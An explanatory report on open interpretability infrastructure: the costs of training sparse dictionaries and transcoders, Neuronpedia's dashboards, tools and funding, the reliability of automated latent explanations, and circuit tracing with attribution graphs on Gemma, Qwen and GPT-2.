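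Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. They say the exact numbers depend on the model and the infrastructure. At the prices assumed above, a month of storage for one site would cost about four times as much as regenerating the activations once. Storage would still save money for Google, which trained about ten released dictionaries per site and retrained others along the way, but not for someone who wants only one or two.

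Another option is to run the model once and train all the dictionaries for a site at the same time. Lieberum and colleagues accept that this would be better if the developer knew every setting in advance. They didn't know every setting, and they wanted to be able to change the sparsity or retrain a dictionary at any time.

Stored activations also have to reach the chips quickly enough. A dictionary has so few layers that each training step is very short, and one training run on Gemma 2 9B reads more than a gibibyte of data per second. Google therefore set up servers that each read part of the data for one site and passed the same batches to several training runs. If one run fell behind, perhaps after a crash, the server could reread the data and supply the batches that run had missed.

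For Llama Scope, He and colleagues made the opposite choice. Their system fills a buffer with activations from the language model, trains the dictionary until it has used half of them, then refills and reshuffles the buffer. A single Nvidia A100 GPU can train a dictionary for an 8-billion-parameter model this way, although the team could also spread the work over several GPUs. But the model has to process the text again for each new width at the same site. With only two widths per site, the extra computation was a reasonable way to avoid needing a large storage system, which few universities have.

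They also used 16-bit numbers, which take half the space of Google's 32-bit ones, and cite Google's work as showing that the two formats perform similarly. Gemma Scope might therefore have needed only about 10 PiB.

Generating activations from a single layer is affordable even for very large models. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations for 3 billion tokens from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. This took about six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each and produced about 33 terabytes of compressed data. At an assumed $2 to $4 per GPU-hour, the 480 GPU-hours would cost $1,000 to $2,000. A simpler method on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week. To get the faster speed, Goodfire had to modify SGLang, a program for running large models efficiently, so that it copied the activations out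 without slowing the model down. SGLang also mixes tokens from unrelated texts and splits long texts into pieces, so Goodfire's engineers wrote code to match each activation with its original token.

### Dictionaries that span several layers

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) take more compute to train because they need decoder weights for every pair of reading and writing layers. With the same number of latents per layer, doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the weights and, in a simple implementation, the compute.

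McDougall and colleagues avoided most of the extra compute by adapting OpenAI's sparse kernels, which are pieces of code that skip multiplications by zero. Training an ordinary dictionary involves six large matrix multiplications: one for the encoder, one for the decoder and four to work out how to adjust the weights. If only 100 of 131,000 latents are active on a token, five of the six deal almost entirely with zeros. The other, in which the encoder scores every latent, still has to run in full. Gao and colleagues write that sparse kernels can in theory reduce compute to as little as a sixth. Google's 45-millisecond timing for the first Gemma Scope is consistent with running all six multiplications in full, which suggests that Google did not use this method in 2024.

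The method helps CLTs even more, because sparse kernels skip most of the computation in the decoder, the part that grows with the square of the number of layers. Most of the remaining computation is in the encoder and grows only linearly with the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues report that their effective compute also grew linearly. The decoder still has to fit in memory, so they split its weights across many chips.

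They also started their CLTs and crosscoders from the weights of finished single-layer dictionaries. This shortens the total training time because single-layer dictionaries are quicker to train and easier to spread over many machines. In the crosscoder they examined, the latents' directions stayed fairly close to their starting points, which suggests that the single-layer dictionaries had already learned much of what was needed. Joining several dictionaries produces more active latents than they wanted, so they began training with a high target for L0 and lowered it over 50,000 steps.

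### Sharing a dictionary between layers

Neighbouring layers often have similar activations because each sublayer only adds to the residual stream. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) used this similarity in *Group-SAE* to train one dictionary per group of layers instead of one per layer. Training one per layer takes A + LT compute, where A is the compute needed to produce the activations, T is the compute needed to train one dictionary and L is the number of layers. With G groups, the total falls to A + GT.

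To form the groups, they measured the average angle between different layers' activations on 10 million tokens and repeatedly merged the most similar layers. They chose the smallest number of groups that kept the layers within each group similar enough. They trained each shared dictionary on a billion activations, each from a randomly chosen layer in the group.

They tested this on three models from Pythia, a family of open models made for research.

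| Model | Groups | Cost with one dictionary per layer | Cost with groups | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M (12 layers) | 6 | 1.34 × 10^18 | 0.77 × 10^18 | 42.5% |
| Pythia 410M (24 layers) | 9 | 4.73 × 10^18 | 2.21 × 10^18 | 53.3% |
| Pythia 1B (16 layers) | 6 | 12.48 × 10^18 | 5.77 × 10^18 | 53.7% |

The dictionaries captured about 1.5 percentage points less of the variance, and their reconstructions damaged the model's predictions slightly more. Explanations of the latents scored about as well as before. When Ghilardi and colleagues instead saved the same amount of compute by giving every layer its own smaller dictionary, the reconstructions raised Pythia 1B's prediction loss by 8.1%, compared with 6.4% for the shared dictionaries.

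A developer on a tight budget could reasonably use this method for a residual-stream suite. Ghilardi and colleagues tested it only on residual-stream dictionaries, in models of up to a billion parameters, so evidence for larger models is still missing. They also did not test whether transcoders can share latents in this way, which matters for attribution graphs because they depend on knowing what each MLP layer adds.

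### Costs that the figures leave out

The formula covers only training runs that produced a finished dictionary. Developers also train many dictionaries to choose settings or compare methods. Gao and colleagues tried several learning rates and penalties for each of three rival designs on GPT-2 small. A full grid of these settings has 71 combinations, and each run went through 6.4 billion tokens six or eight times. At a width of 32K, the full grid would take about 9 × 10^20 operations, enough to train 20 of Google's 131K dictionaries, even though GPT-2 small is a far smaller model. Llama Scope also trained ReLU dictionaries across its layers, sites and widths to compare them with its TopK ones, which may have doubled the number of runs.

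Some runs fail or need repairs. At large scale, the extra loss term that Gao and colleagues used to revive dead latents occasionally produced invalid numbers, so they set it to zero in those cases to keep the run from collapsing. On GPT-4, they also limited the size of each training update because training became unstable at higher learning rates. None of the developers reports how much compute went into failed runs.

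Staff time may have cost as much as the hardware. The Gemma Scope paper has ten authors and the Gemma Scope 2 paper has six, but neither reports how long they worked. At an assumed $400,000 per person per year, including overheads, three person-years would cost $1.2 million, within the range estimated for Gemma Scope's compute and storage. The second suite probably needed less new engineering for its size. McDougall and colleagues adapted the first suite's training code and tutorial, and McDougall did most of the work.

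Someone also has to interpret the latents. Ghilardi and colleagues note that this can cost thousands of dollars even when a language model writes the explanations. A suite with millions of latents needs a great many explanations. For most of the large suites, Neuronpedia has done most of this work and covered most of the cost of hosting the results.

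## How does Neuronpedia turn released weights into a public tool?

A dictionary's weights are tables of numbers that don't show what any latent responds to. To find that out, Neuronpedia's staff have to run text through the language model and collect examples of what each latent responds to. They publish the results for each dictionary, so visitors can look up a latent without using a GPU or writing code. The site belongs to Decode Research, a small group co-founded by Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, and Joseph Bloom, who trained the GPT-2 dictionaries of February 2024.

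### One latent, from weights to web page

A Neuronpedia feature dashboard is a web page that describes one latent and normally shows the passages that activated it most strongly. One Gemma Scope dictionary has 131,072 latents and covers the residual stream at layer 9 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. To make its dashboards, Neuronpedia ran the model on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens from the Pile, a public text collection, and recorded where each latent fired and how strongly. Latent 20156, for example, fired on 0.003% of the tokens, or about 90 of 3.1 million.

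This is a small sample compared with the billions of tokens used in training. A latent that fires once in ten million tokens would probably have no examples. The passages are also short, so a dashboard cannot show that a latent depends on something several hundred tokens earlier.

The next step needs only weights. The language model has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the dot product of that vector with the latent's decoder direction estimates how much the latent promotes the token:

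promotion of token t = (decoder direction) · (output vector of t)

The highest values for latent 20156 are about 2.2 for "Dashboard" and 2.1 for "dashboard", followed by "dashboards" at 1.6 and "DASH" at 1.2. The most strongly suppressed tokens, including "wine" and "bite", have values of only about −0.3 and no obvious connection to each other. The calculation leaves out the 32 layers after the dictionary's position, so the list can be misleading when those layers transform the latent's contribution.

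A language model then writes the explanation. Latent 20156 has two, produced by different prompting methods. GPT-4o mini described the latent as references to a dashboard interface or related components in code, while a small Gemini model wrote just "dashboard". The longer explanation comes from a method that OpenAI published in 2023, which gives the language model a list of tokens with the latent's strength on each. Lin later changed that method, as Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits* describes, by adding the promoted tokens and asking for shorter answers without openings such as "phrases related to". Another method, Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, imitates the one Anthropic used for its attribution graphs. It gives the language model 24 tokens around each peak, the token at the peak and the ten most promoted tokens. The one-word explanation comes from Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*,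 which gives fewer instructions and relies on a more capable language model.

Visitors can also type a phrase to find the latents, out of about 50 million, whose explanations are closest to it in meaning. This fails if the explanation is wrong, so Neuronpedia also offers a search that runs the visitor's text through the model and lists the latents that fire most strongly on it. On a latent's dashboard, visitors can enter a new sentence to see whether the latent fires. They can also steer the model with the latent, request another explanation or vote on the existing ones. Other programs can do all of this through an API, which opened in March 2024. To reduce the load on its GPUs, the site saves the results of searches and steering runs and reuses them when someone opens the same page again.

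### Forty million dashboards

Google DeepMind's release of Gemma Scope made this work far larger. In a grant application on Manifund, a charitable funding website, Decode Research said it planned to make 40 million dashboards for Gemma Scope, each with an automatic explanation. The team had already made about 20% of them and wanted the money only for computing. Neel Nanda, a co-author of Gemma Scope, had suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it. The page gives no amount.

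At 2024 prices, EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Meta's Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 by earlier methods. At the same price per latent, 40 million explanations would cost roughly $35,000 to $230,000, while the earlier methods would have cost over $5 million. Explaining a single dictionary of 131,072 latents would cost about $110 to $740, which is comparable to the $500 to $1,000 estimated above for training it. Running the model over 3 million tokens adds very little to the cost. Neuronpedia's use of small, cheap models for many explanations makes sense at the scale of 40 million, although cheaper models may write worse explanations.

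### One library for every suite

Researchers can inspect a few latents on a web page, but they need the dictionary itself to run an experiment on thousands of texts. Developers publish their weights under different names and in different formats, so without a shared tool, researchers would have to write new loading code for each suite. Decode Research's free Python library, *SAELens*, loads the weights with a single function. The user names a release and a dictionary, such as "layer_12/width_16k/canonical" in Gemma Scope, and gets back an object that works like any other dictionary in the library. The word "canonical" selects one of the several sparsity levels that Google published, so researchers who don't need a particular level use the same dictionary and can compare their results.

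The SAELens library has a registry of known releases, but it can also load dictionaries from a user's own disk or from any suitably tagged repository on Hugging Face, the main public host for model weights. Decode Research's *Usage Guide* gives the same command for registered releases and Hugging Face repositories. A volunteer can therefore publish a dictionary that others can use without waiting for Neuronpedia to add it. Google directs users to SAELens to load Gemma Scope 2, so even the largest developer relies on Decode's software to reach its users.

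SAELens, which Bloom wrote, also trains dictionaries. An early description, *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, refers users to a companion library, SAE-Vis, for making dashboards on their own computers. The code has an MIT licence, so companies can use it too.

### From a game to an archive

Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, before any of the large suites existed. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) describes how it became a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop, in which players proposed explanations and a language model scored them. The game was meant to collect enough good human explanations to train a model to write its own. Players submitted over 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. An earlier progress report by Lin on Manifund puts the total at about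 20,000, perhaps because Lin counted differently there.

The game served only one research question, and Lin closed it in early 2024 on Bloom's advice. Bloom's 12 dictionaries were among the first on the new site. They had about 295,000 latents, each with its own dashboard, which was already far more than the players could have explained by hand.

In early 2025 Lin's team paused work on most new features for two months to prepare the code for publication. The release on 31 March 2025 included all the site's public data, more than 4 terabytes covering 11 models. It contained over 60 million latents, 50 million explanations and 3 billion recorded activations, or about 50 activations per latent. If those round figures are close to the true totals, at least one latent in six had no explanation.

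Anyone can now run a private copy, so a company or university can use one to examine unpublished dictionaries. The software is split into separate services, so a group can keep the web pages and replace the program that runs the models. Researchers can also build new features for the public site. Previously, Lin wrote, each collaboration had to wait for Neuronpedia's own engineers. Lin still expected those engineers to do most of the work in the near term, because the code was hard for newcomers to extend.

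### Who pays, and who does the work?

Lin did most of the work on Neuronpedia in its first year. In the request for funding on Manifund, Lin reported working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the programming, design, repairs, support and fundraising. Early grants were $2,500 from Austin Chen of Manifund and $25,000 from another funder. Chen estimated that just the first few weeks of engineering would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the open market. By 9 February 2024 the money had run out, and Lin was paying the bills personally.

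Lin asked for $250,000 to cover a year. About $90,000 was for taxes, $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases, $3,000 a month for contractors, and most of the rest for living costs. Lin considered this close to the minimum, since the site then hosted only GPT-2 small, which can run without a GPU. The total was below the lowest estimate above for Gemma Scope's compute and storage.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for reducing risks from advanced AI, then supported the site. By the time Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, who wrote *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, applied for a separate research grant, projects associated with Bloom had received over $500,000 through Decode Research and Neuronpedia. This is the largest documented total, but it isn't broken down by funder or project. The 2025 announcement also includes thanks to AISTOF, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and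 OpenAI's Superalignment team. Neuronpedia now also lists Open Philanthropy, Anthropic and Manifund as supporters, but doesn't give amounts.

These grants are not steady income. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists recommendations worth about $34 million, none for Decode Research, though it does not show whether Decode applied. Decode also accepts public donations through Ashgro, an organisation that handles money for small charitable projects.

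Neuronpedia's team is small, so losing one person can matter a great deal. The request for the 40 million dashboards lists three people: Bloom, Lin and Curt Tigges. When Tigges left, Nanda wrote on Manifund that the group had lost its main member with a research background. Nanda encouraged David Chanin, who had worked on feature absorption, to apply for a grant to join, and funded the request in full.

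Neuronpedia's funders are often the people whose research it displays. Nanda helped make Gemma Scope, and Anthropic's releases are prominent on the home page. This gives the funders a good reason to keep the site running, but the funding and new material could both stop if the large labs lost interest in dictionaries. Because the code and data are open, somebody else could then restore the pages, though they would need engineers who understood the system and GPUs for the live features.

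### A faster engine for live requests

Serving a finished dashboard takes little compute because the site only reads it from a database. A live test or steering run needs a language model in GPU memory, which costs more as the site adds larger models. Research libraries give full access to a model's internal activations but run much more slowly than general-purpose serving programs, which give little access.

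Neuronpedia turns released weights into a public tool with interp-engine, which Lin released as free software on 31 August 2026 (Lin, 2026, *Introducing*). It builds on vLLM, a widely used serving program, and lets users read and change activations at 34 standard points in a model. These points have the same names in every model design, so an experiment written for Gemma needs less rewriting for Qwen.

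Lin, the engine's developer, reports that it has over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's Transformers library on large models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and that it finished one generation about seven times faster in a demonstration with the same model. The two figures probably differ because throughput counts all the tokens a machine processes per second, and vLLM gains most when it handles many requests together. Transformers is also relatively slow at serving models, so the 40-fold figure doesn't measure how much the extra access slows the engine compared with ordinary vLLM.

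Lin's team compared the outputs for more than 50 models with those of other programs and found errors in some of those programs. Visitors get larger models, longer texts and higher request limits.

### How far can the explanations be trusted?

An explanation is a guess that a language model makes from a few examples. Researchers score it by checking whether a reader who has only the explanation can predict where the latent fires. In OpenAI's 2023 method, which Neuronpedia used for its game, a language model estimates how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between these estimates and the actual values.

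Newer methods use simpler questions and cost less. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a common version called detection in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They gave GPT-4o mini up to 15 passages on which a latent fired strongly and asked for a short description. A second copy of the model then received the description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the latent, and had to decide whether each passage did. The score is the fraction it got right, so guessing gives 0.5. In a related test called fuzzing, certain tokens in the passages are marked, and the model decides whether the latent fired on those tokens.

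Both tests measure how well the explanation fits the latent, but not whether the latent corresponds to anything the language model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Anything a copy retains about language comes from any weights that were not replaced.

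The researchers made several versions of the model. One had random weights with the same average and spread as the trained weights. Another kept the trained vectors that represent each token at the input and output, and randomised the rest. A third was the model before its first training step. As a control, they used the trained model but replaced each token with fresh random noise, so even the same word was replaced by different noise each time. They sampled 100 latents from each dictionary, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the explanations and judged them by fuzzing. The score is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

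The scores for the randomised models were much closer to those of the trained models than to the control. This held across model sizes and layers, and Heap and colleagues got similar results when they repeated part of the experiment with ten times as much training text. The paper also shows individual latents from a fully randomised model:

| Fuzzing score | Explanation, in short | What the printed examples have in common |
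|---|---|---|
| 0.960 | The word "vegetables" | "vegetables" |
| 0.979 | Four-digit numbers, especially 2009, and the ending "-ceiver" | "ceiver", as in "receiver" |
| 0.946 | Polite expressions of gratitude | "cou", as in "couple" |
| 0.937 | An organisation, group or place where people gather | "thel", as in "Ethel" |

The first explanation is correct, but it describes a property of the text. A dictionary can find a word in any network that gives that word a similar vector each time. The last two explanations look plainly wrong despite their high scores. They may score well because the same fragment is marked in one passage after another, which looks deliberate to the judge whatever the explanation. These cases are not typical of all latents from randomised models, since others scored much lower, some below 0.7.

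Defenders of dictionaries can reasonably reply that latents that fire on a single word are the easiest to explain, and that randomised models produce a lot of them. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had already trained a dictionary on a one-layer model with random weights and found many single-token latents, but they could make little sense of the others. Heap and colleagues' own data support the same distinction. The spread of each latent's activity over different tokens grew in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract ideas, but stayed low in randomised models. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different words and still had accurate explanations. Heap and colleagues accept that dictionaries may capture more from trained models, and limit their criticism to average scores.

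Other measures do separate trained models from random ones. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, including Lin and Bloom, ran a similar comparison for *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for dictionaries. Dictionaries from the trained model scored only slightly higher on automated interpretation but much higher on detecting labelled properties with a few latents. On another test, which measures whether removing latents damages one probe without harming others, the random model's dictionaries did better. Using several tests is therefore safer than using one, but the results should still be compared with those from a random model.

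Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and restricted the dictionary instead. They kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. Explanations of 200 latents scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a normal dictionary. This is only limited evidence that the score misses a poor dictionary, because the encoder was free to learn and a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that point. When they fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, so the score does detect a badly damaged dictionary.

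Automated interpretation is less useful for choosing between good dictionaries. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same Gemma Scope dictionary five times and got nearly the same result each time (mean 0.839, standard deviation 0.004). But when Chanin trained four variants of one design, the scores did not reliably distinguish them. A small difference between two dictionaries' scores may come from the random starting point of their training.

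Neuronpedia's explanations are therefore most useful for finding candidates that researchers then have to test. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues propose a stronger test, which is to change the latent's value and check whether the effect on the model's output can be explained. They found that this accounts for some latents that the usual methods miss. The site's live tools allow a simple version of this test. For latent 20156, a visitor could enter a sentence about a car's instrument panel that never uses the word "dashboard". If the latent doesn't activate, the one-word explanation is probably the better of the two, and the visitor could then use steering to see whether the latent makes Gemma write the word.

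## How do the open circuit-tracing tools work, and what have they shown?

A dashboard describes one latent at a time, but a model usually produces a word through many latents spread over several layers. Circuit tracing produces a graph of how those latents combine. Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 study of one of its own models, but there was no public code for it. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, working with Decode Research, then wrote circuit-tracer, a free library that Anthropic announced on 29 May 2025. Two weeks later, Lin (2025) announced in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that people could also generate graphs on Neuronpedia.

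### From a prompt to a graph

The library needs a transcoder for every MLP layer. It runs the model on a prompt, records which latents are active at each token, and uses the transcoders in place of the MLPs. Hanna and colleagues call this combination a replacement model.

The transcoders alone don't make the model easy to follow, because attention and normalisation also depend on the input. Attention weights set how much information each token takes from each earlier one, and normalisation rescales the vector before each sublayer. The library records both on the original prompt and holds them fixed. Each latent's score, its value before the activation function, is then a simple sum of contributions from the input tokens and earlier latents. Every contribution is an edge in the attribution graph:

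edge weight = (strength of the earlier latent) × (change in the later latent's score per unit of strength)

This extends Dunefsky and colleagues' formula for two latents on the same token. The second factor now includes paths through attention, so an edge can connect different tokens, but its value holds only for this prompt.

A transcoder never reproduces its MLP perfectly, so the library adds an error node for each layer and token to hold whatever the transcoder missed. With these nodes included, the contributions add up to what the real model computed. But error nodes have no dashboards or examples, so nobody can interpret them.

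Suppose a later latent promotes the word "Austin" and has these incoming edges (the numbers are invented, and constant offsets are left out):

| Source | Strength | Effect per unit | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent for Texas | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Latent for capital cities | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Input token "Dallas" | | | 1.0 |
| Latent for other cities | 3 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Error nodes | | | 0.4 |
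| Total score | | | 5.0 |

If the graph is right, setting the Texas latent to zero and holding everything else fixed should lower the later latent's score from 5 to 2. If that latent had a threshold of 2.5, it would stop firing. In an ordinary intervention, other latents can change too, so the total effect may be larger or smaller than the effect shown by a single edge. The library can also block these indirect changes so that researchers can test the direct effect alone.

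Older methods either reran the model with each active latent switched off in turn or used faster but less accurate estimates. If attention and normalisation are held fixed, one backward pass from a latent gives the exact contribution of everything before it to that latent. The library starts from the most likely next tokens, taking enough to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

The full graph is too dense to read, so the library ranks nodes by their total influence on the output, including influence through other latents. By default, it keeps the highest-ranked nodes that together account for 80% of that influence, then prunes the edges in a similar way. The user reads the remaining latents' dashboards, labels each latent and groups those with similar meanings into supernodes.

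### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The standard demonstration is to ask a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could first work out that the state is Texas and then recall that its capital is Austin, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Both would give the same answer, so the output alone doesn't show which one the model used.

Hanna and colleagues traced this prompt in Gemma 2 2B with a CLT that has 2.5 million latents. The graph contained a group of Texas latents between Dallas and Austin. When they replaced Dallas with Oakland, they found a corresponding group for California.

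They then replaced Texas with California inside the model without changing the prompt. At the Dallas token, and only in layers 16 to 21, they multiplied the Texas latents by −4 and set the California latents to ten times their original values. If the model uses the state to choose the capital, it should now answer Sacramento.

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
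| Sacramento | Not in the top five | 30.3% |
| San | Not in the top five | 11.2% |
| not | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| the | 5.3% | 4.1% |

This result is more convincing than a drop in the probability of Austin would have been, because damage to almost any important part of the model could cause such a drop. Random damage would be very unlikely to produce the other state's capital, and the unrelated words "not" and "the" barely changed. But the multipliers are far outside the normal range, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model relies on the Texas latents in ordinary use.

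*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) helps with this because it is a larger study with milder interventions. Patel, Zhang and Hu wrote 100 similar questions, half about US states and half about countries. They used the same Gemma model with Gemma Scope's single-layer transcoders, and had a language model group the latents. The language model found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of the 100 graphs. Two of the remaining three graphs contained the latents, but the language model missed them. Setting the group to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling it raised that probability, even on questions Gemma had originally got wrong.

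The two-step explanation is incomplete. Graphs for the Dallas prompt also contain paths from Dallas to Austin that don't pass through Texas, so the model seems to combine both methods.

Hanna and colleagues also used the Gemma Scope transcoders on a Spanish prompt about the sport Michael Jordan plays. Gemma normally continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set the latents for Spanish to −2 times their original values, it continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The output switched to English but kept the same sport, as expected if the model represents language and sport separately.

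### Do small models plan ahead?

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* is the most detailed study with the open tools so far. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, who wrote it, also helped write circuit-tracer, so it isn't independent evidence of how useful outsiders find the library. They tested whether Qwen-3 models choose a word in advance and then adjust the words leading up to it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant".

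Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably produced "an", doing so in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest models always produced "a". In the 14B model's graphs, latents for the planned word were already active before the article. Setting these latents to zero made the model worse at producing "an". Multiplying them by five on examples that a model had got wrong made "an" much more likely, including in the 4B and 8B models. Boosting random latents did not help.

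In the graph, the planned word seems to work largely through other latents that promote "a" or "an". An accountant latent could also raise the probability of "an" directly, because its direction overlaps with that of "an", but its effect became much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen prevented other latents from reacting.

The researchers found much less planning in poetry. They gave the models 985 first lines of rhyming couplets and asked for the second. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. Its graphs suggested that, near the end of the second line, it retrieved the sound it needed from the end of the first. When the researchers replaced the latents for that sound with those for another, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words the models wrote before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original words did. Anthropic had previously found that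 Claude 3.5 Haiku did build a line towards its rhyming word.

The study covers one model family and mostly simple tasks, but it shows that circuit tracing can give a negative result as well as an attractive example. The experiments take about one day on a fast GPU, or roughly $50 to $100 at the prices assumed above, plus about 3 terabytes of disk space. This price excludes the cost of training the transcoders, because Hanna and Ameisen used ones that the library's developers had trained for Qwen-3.

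### Replications and disagreements

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, a joint assessment of the method. By then EleutherAI had written an open library, Attribute, and Goodfire had built an internal version. These replications reproduced many of Anthropic's findings. Their graphs generally made sense, but had missing pieces and some latents nobody could interpret. People had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. The small open models often gave less interesting results than Claude had.

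In one replication, Goodfire compared the new method's results with an explanation that researchers had already found by other means. It trained CLTs on GPT-2 small and studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. A 2023 study by Hanna and others had identified the parts of GPT-2 that do this. Goodfire's graph contained interpretable latents that contributed to the answer, but it differed somewhat from the earlier explanation. Some latents fired only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and others promoted large numbers whatever the first year was. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

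Lindsey and colleagues suspect that some of these very specific latents arise because the CLT is trained to keep few latents active. They make a similar observation about addition. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with a kind of trigonometry, but attribution graphs show something like a lookup table, with latents for particular combinations of inputs. Transcoders are trained to preserve information but not the geometric arrangement of the numbers, so the graph can match the model's answer to every sum and still fail to show the general method.

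A graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. To find a method the model uses across prompts, researchers have to compare many graphs, as Hanna and Ameisen did with an automatic rule for identifying planning latents. Lindsey and colleagues listed merging graphs from different prompts as an open problem.

### Cross-layer or single-layer transcoders?

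Anthropic's original attribution graphs were based on cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). CLTs take more compute to train than single-layer transcoders, but they can produce shorter graphs because one latent can replace a chain of similar latents in successive layers.

Lindsey and colleagues tested cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) and single-layer transcoders on GPT-2 with 260 prompts. They measured the replacement score, the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that never passes through an error node. CLTs generally scored higher at the same sparsity, even with about the same number of parameters, but single-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse.

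McDougall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Gemma Scope 2. Their CLT graphs needed fewer latents than single-layer ones to account for the same share of influence. The published comparison shows only one prompt, "The National Data Authority (N", on the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, so it is weak evidence of how large the benefit is on other prompts. Adding a direct linear path improved both types of graph. Lindsey and colleagues had found that this path reduced the reconstruction error on GPT-2 but generally did not raise the replacement score. It did help on Llama 3.2 1B, so its value probably depends on the model.

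A shorter graph may also be wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests CLTs on a small logical model whose real computation is known. Suppose the model computes B from A in one layer and C from B in a later one. Because a CLT latent can write to later layers, one that detects A can write both B and C. The reconstruction is accurate and uses fewer latents, so the sparsity penalty favours it, but the graph shows C coming straight from A. Latents in a single-layer transcoder can't skip B this way because they write only to their own layer.

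This matters because attribution graphs are mainly used to find intermediate steps, like the one in the Dallas example. A missing step in a CLT graph is therefore weak evidence that the model skipped it. Both types of transcoder are available for Gemma 2 2B and the two smallest Gemma 3 models, so researchers can check important results on those models with both.

### Error nodes

In many of the graphs that Lindsey and colleagues examined, error nodes had so much influence that they blocked the important paths. Better transcoders reduce this problem, but progress has been modest. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets layers share one limit on the number of active latents, so that a layer with more to represent can use more of them. With 360 latents per token, this raised the average replacement score over 100 prompts by 0.04 compared with separate limits.

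The replacement score uses error nodes to correct each layer, so mistakes don't accumulate. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the transcoders could run the model by themselves. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues for also measuring how closely the predictions match the original model's when transcoders replace every MLP without correction. Lindsey and colleagues found that one measure can improve while the other worsens. When they trained GPT-2's transcoders further to match the model's predictions, the difference between the two sets of predictions (KL divergence) fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

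Another response is to trace circuits through the model's own neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons gave circuits as sparse as those from SAEs. About 100 neurons were enough on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. This seriously challenges the economic case for transcoders, because neurons come with the model and need no extra training. But neurons may be harder to interpret when the question is about an abstract concept rather than a grammatical rule.

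### Explaining attention

Holding attention fixed makes the calculation possible, but it leaves out part of the explanation. The Dallas graph shows information about Texas moving from the Dallas token to the end of the prompt, but not why the last token attended to Dallas instead of another word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to fill this gap. A model decides how much one token attends to another by computing a score from the vectors at both positions. If each vector is a sum of latents, the score is a sum over pairs:

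attention score = Σ (strength of latent i at the later token) × (strength of latent j at the earlier token) × (match between i and j)

The largest terms show which pairs of latents caused the attention. For example, a latent for "needs a state" at the last token might match a latent for "Texas" at the Dallas token. The method can also divide an edge among the attention heads (the parallel units within an attention sublayer) that carried it.

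OpenMOSS, the Fudan team behind Llama Scope, replaced the attention layers as well. Its method, Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), breaks each layer into many simple units, only a few of which are active on any token. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), the team combined Lorsa with transcoders on a two-layer model. The resulting graph clearly showed how the model continues a repeated sequence, but the model was too simple for more interesting behaviour.

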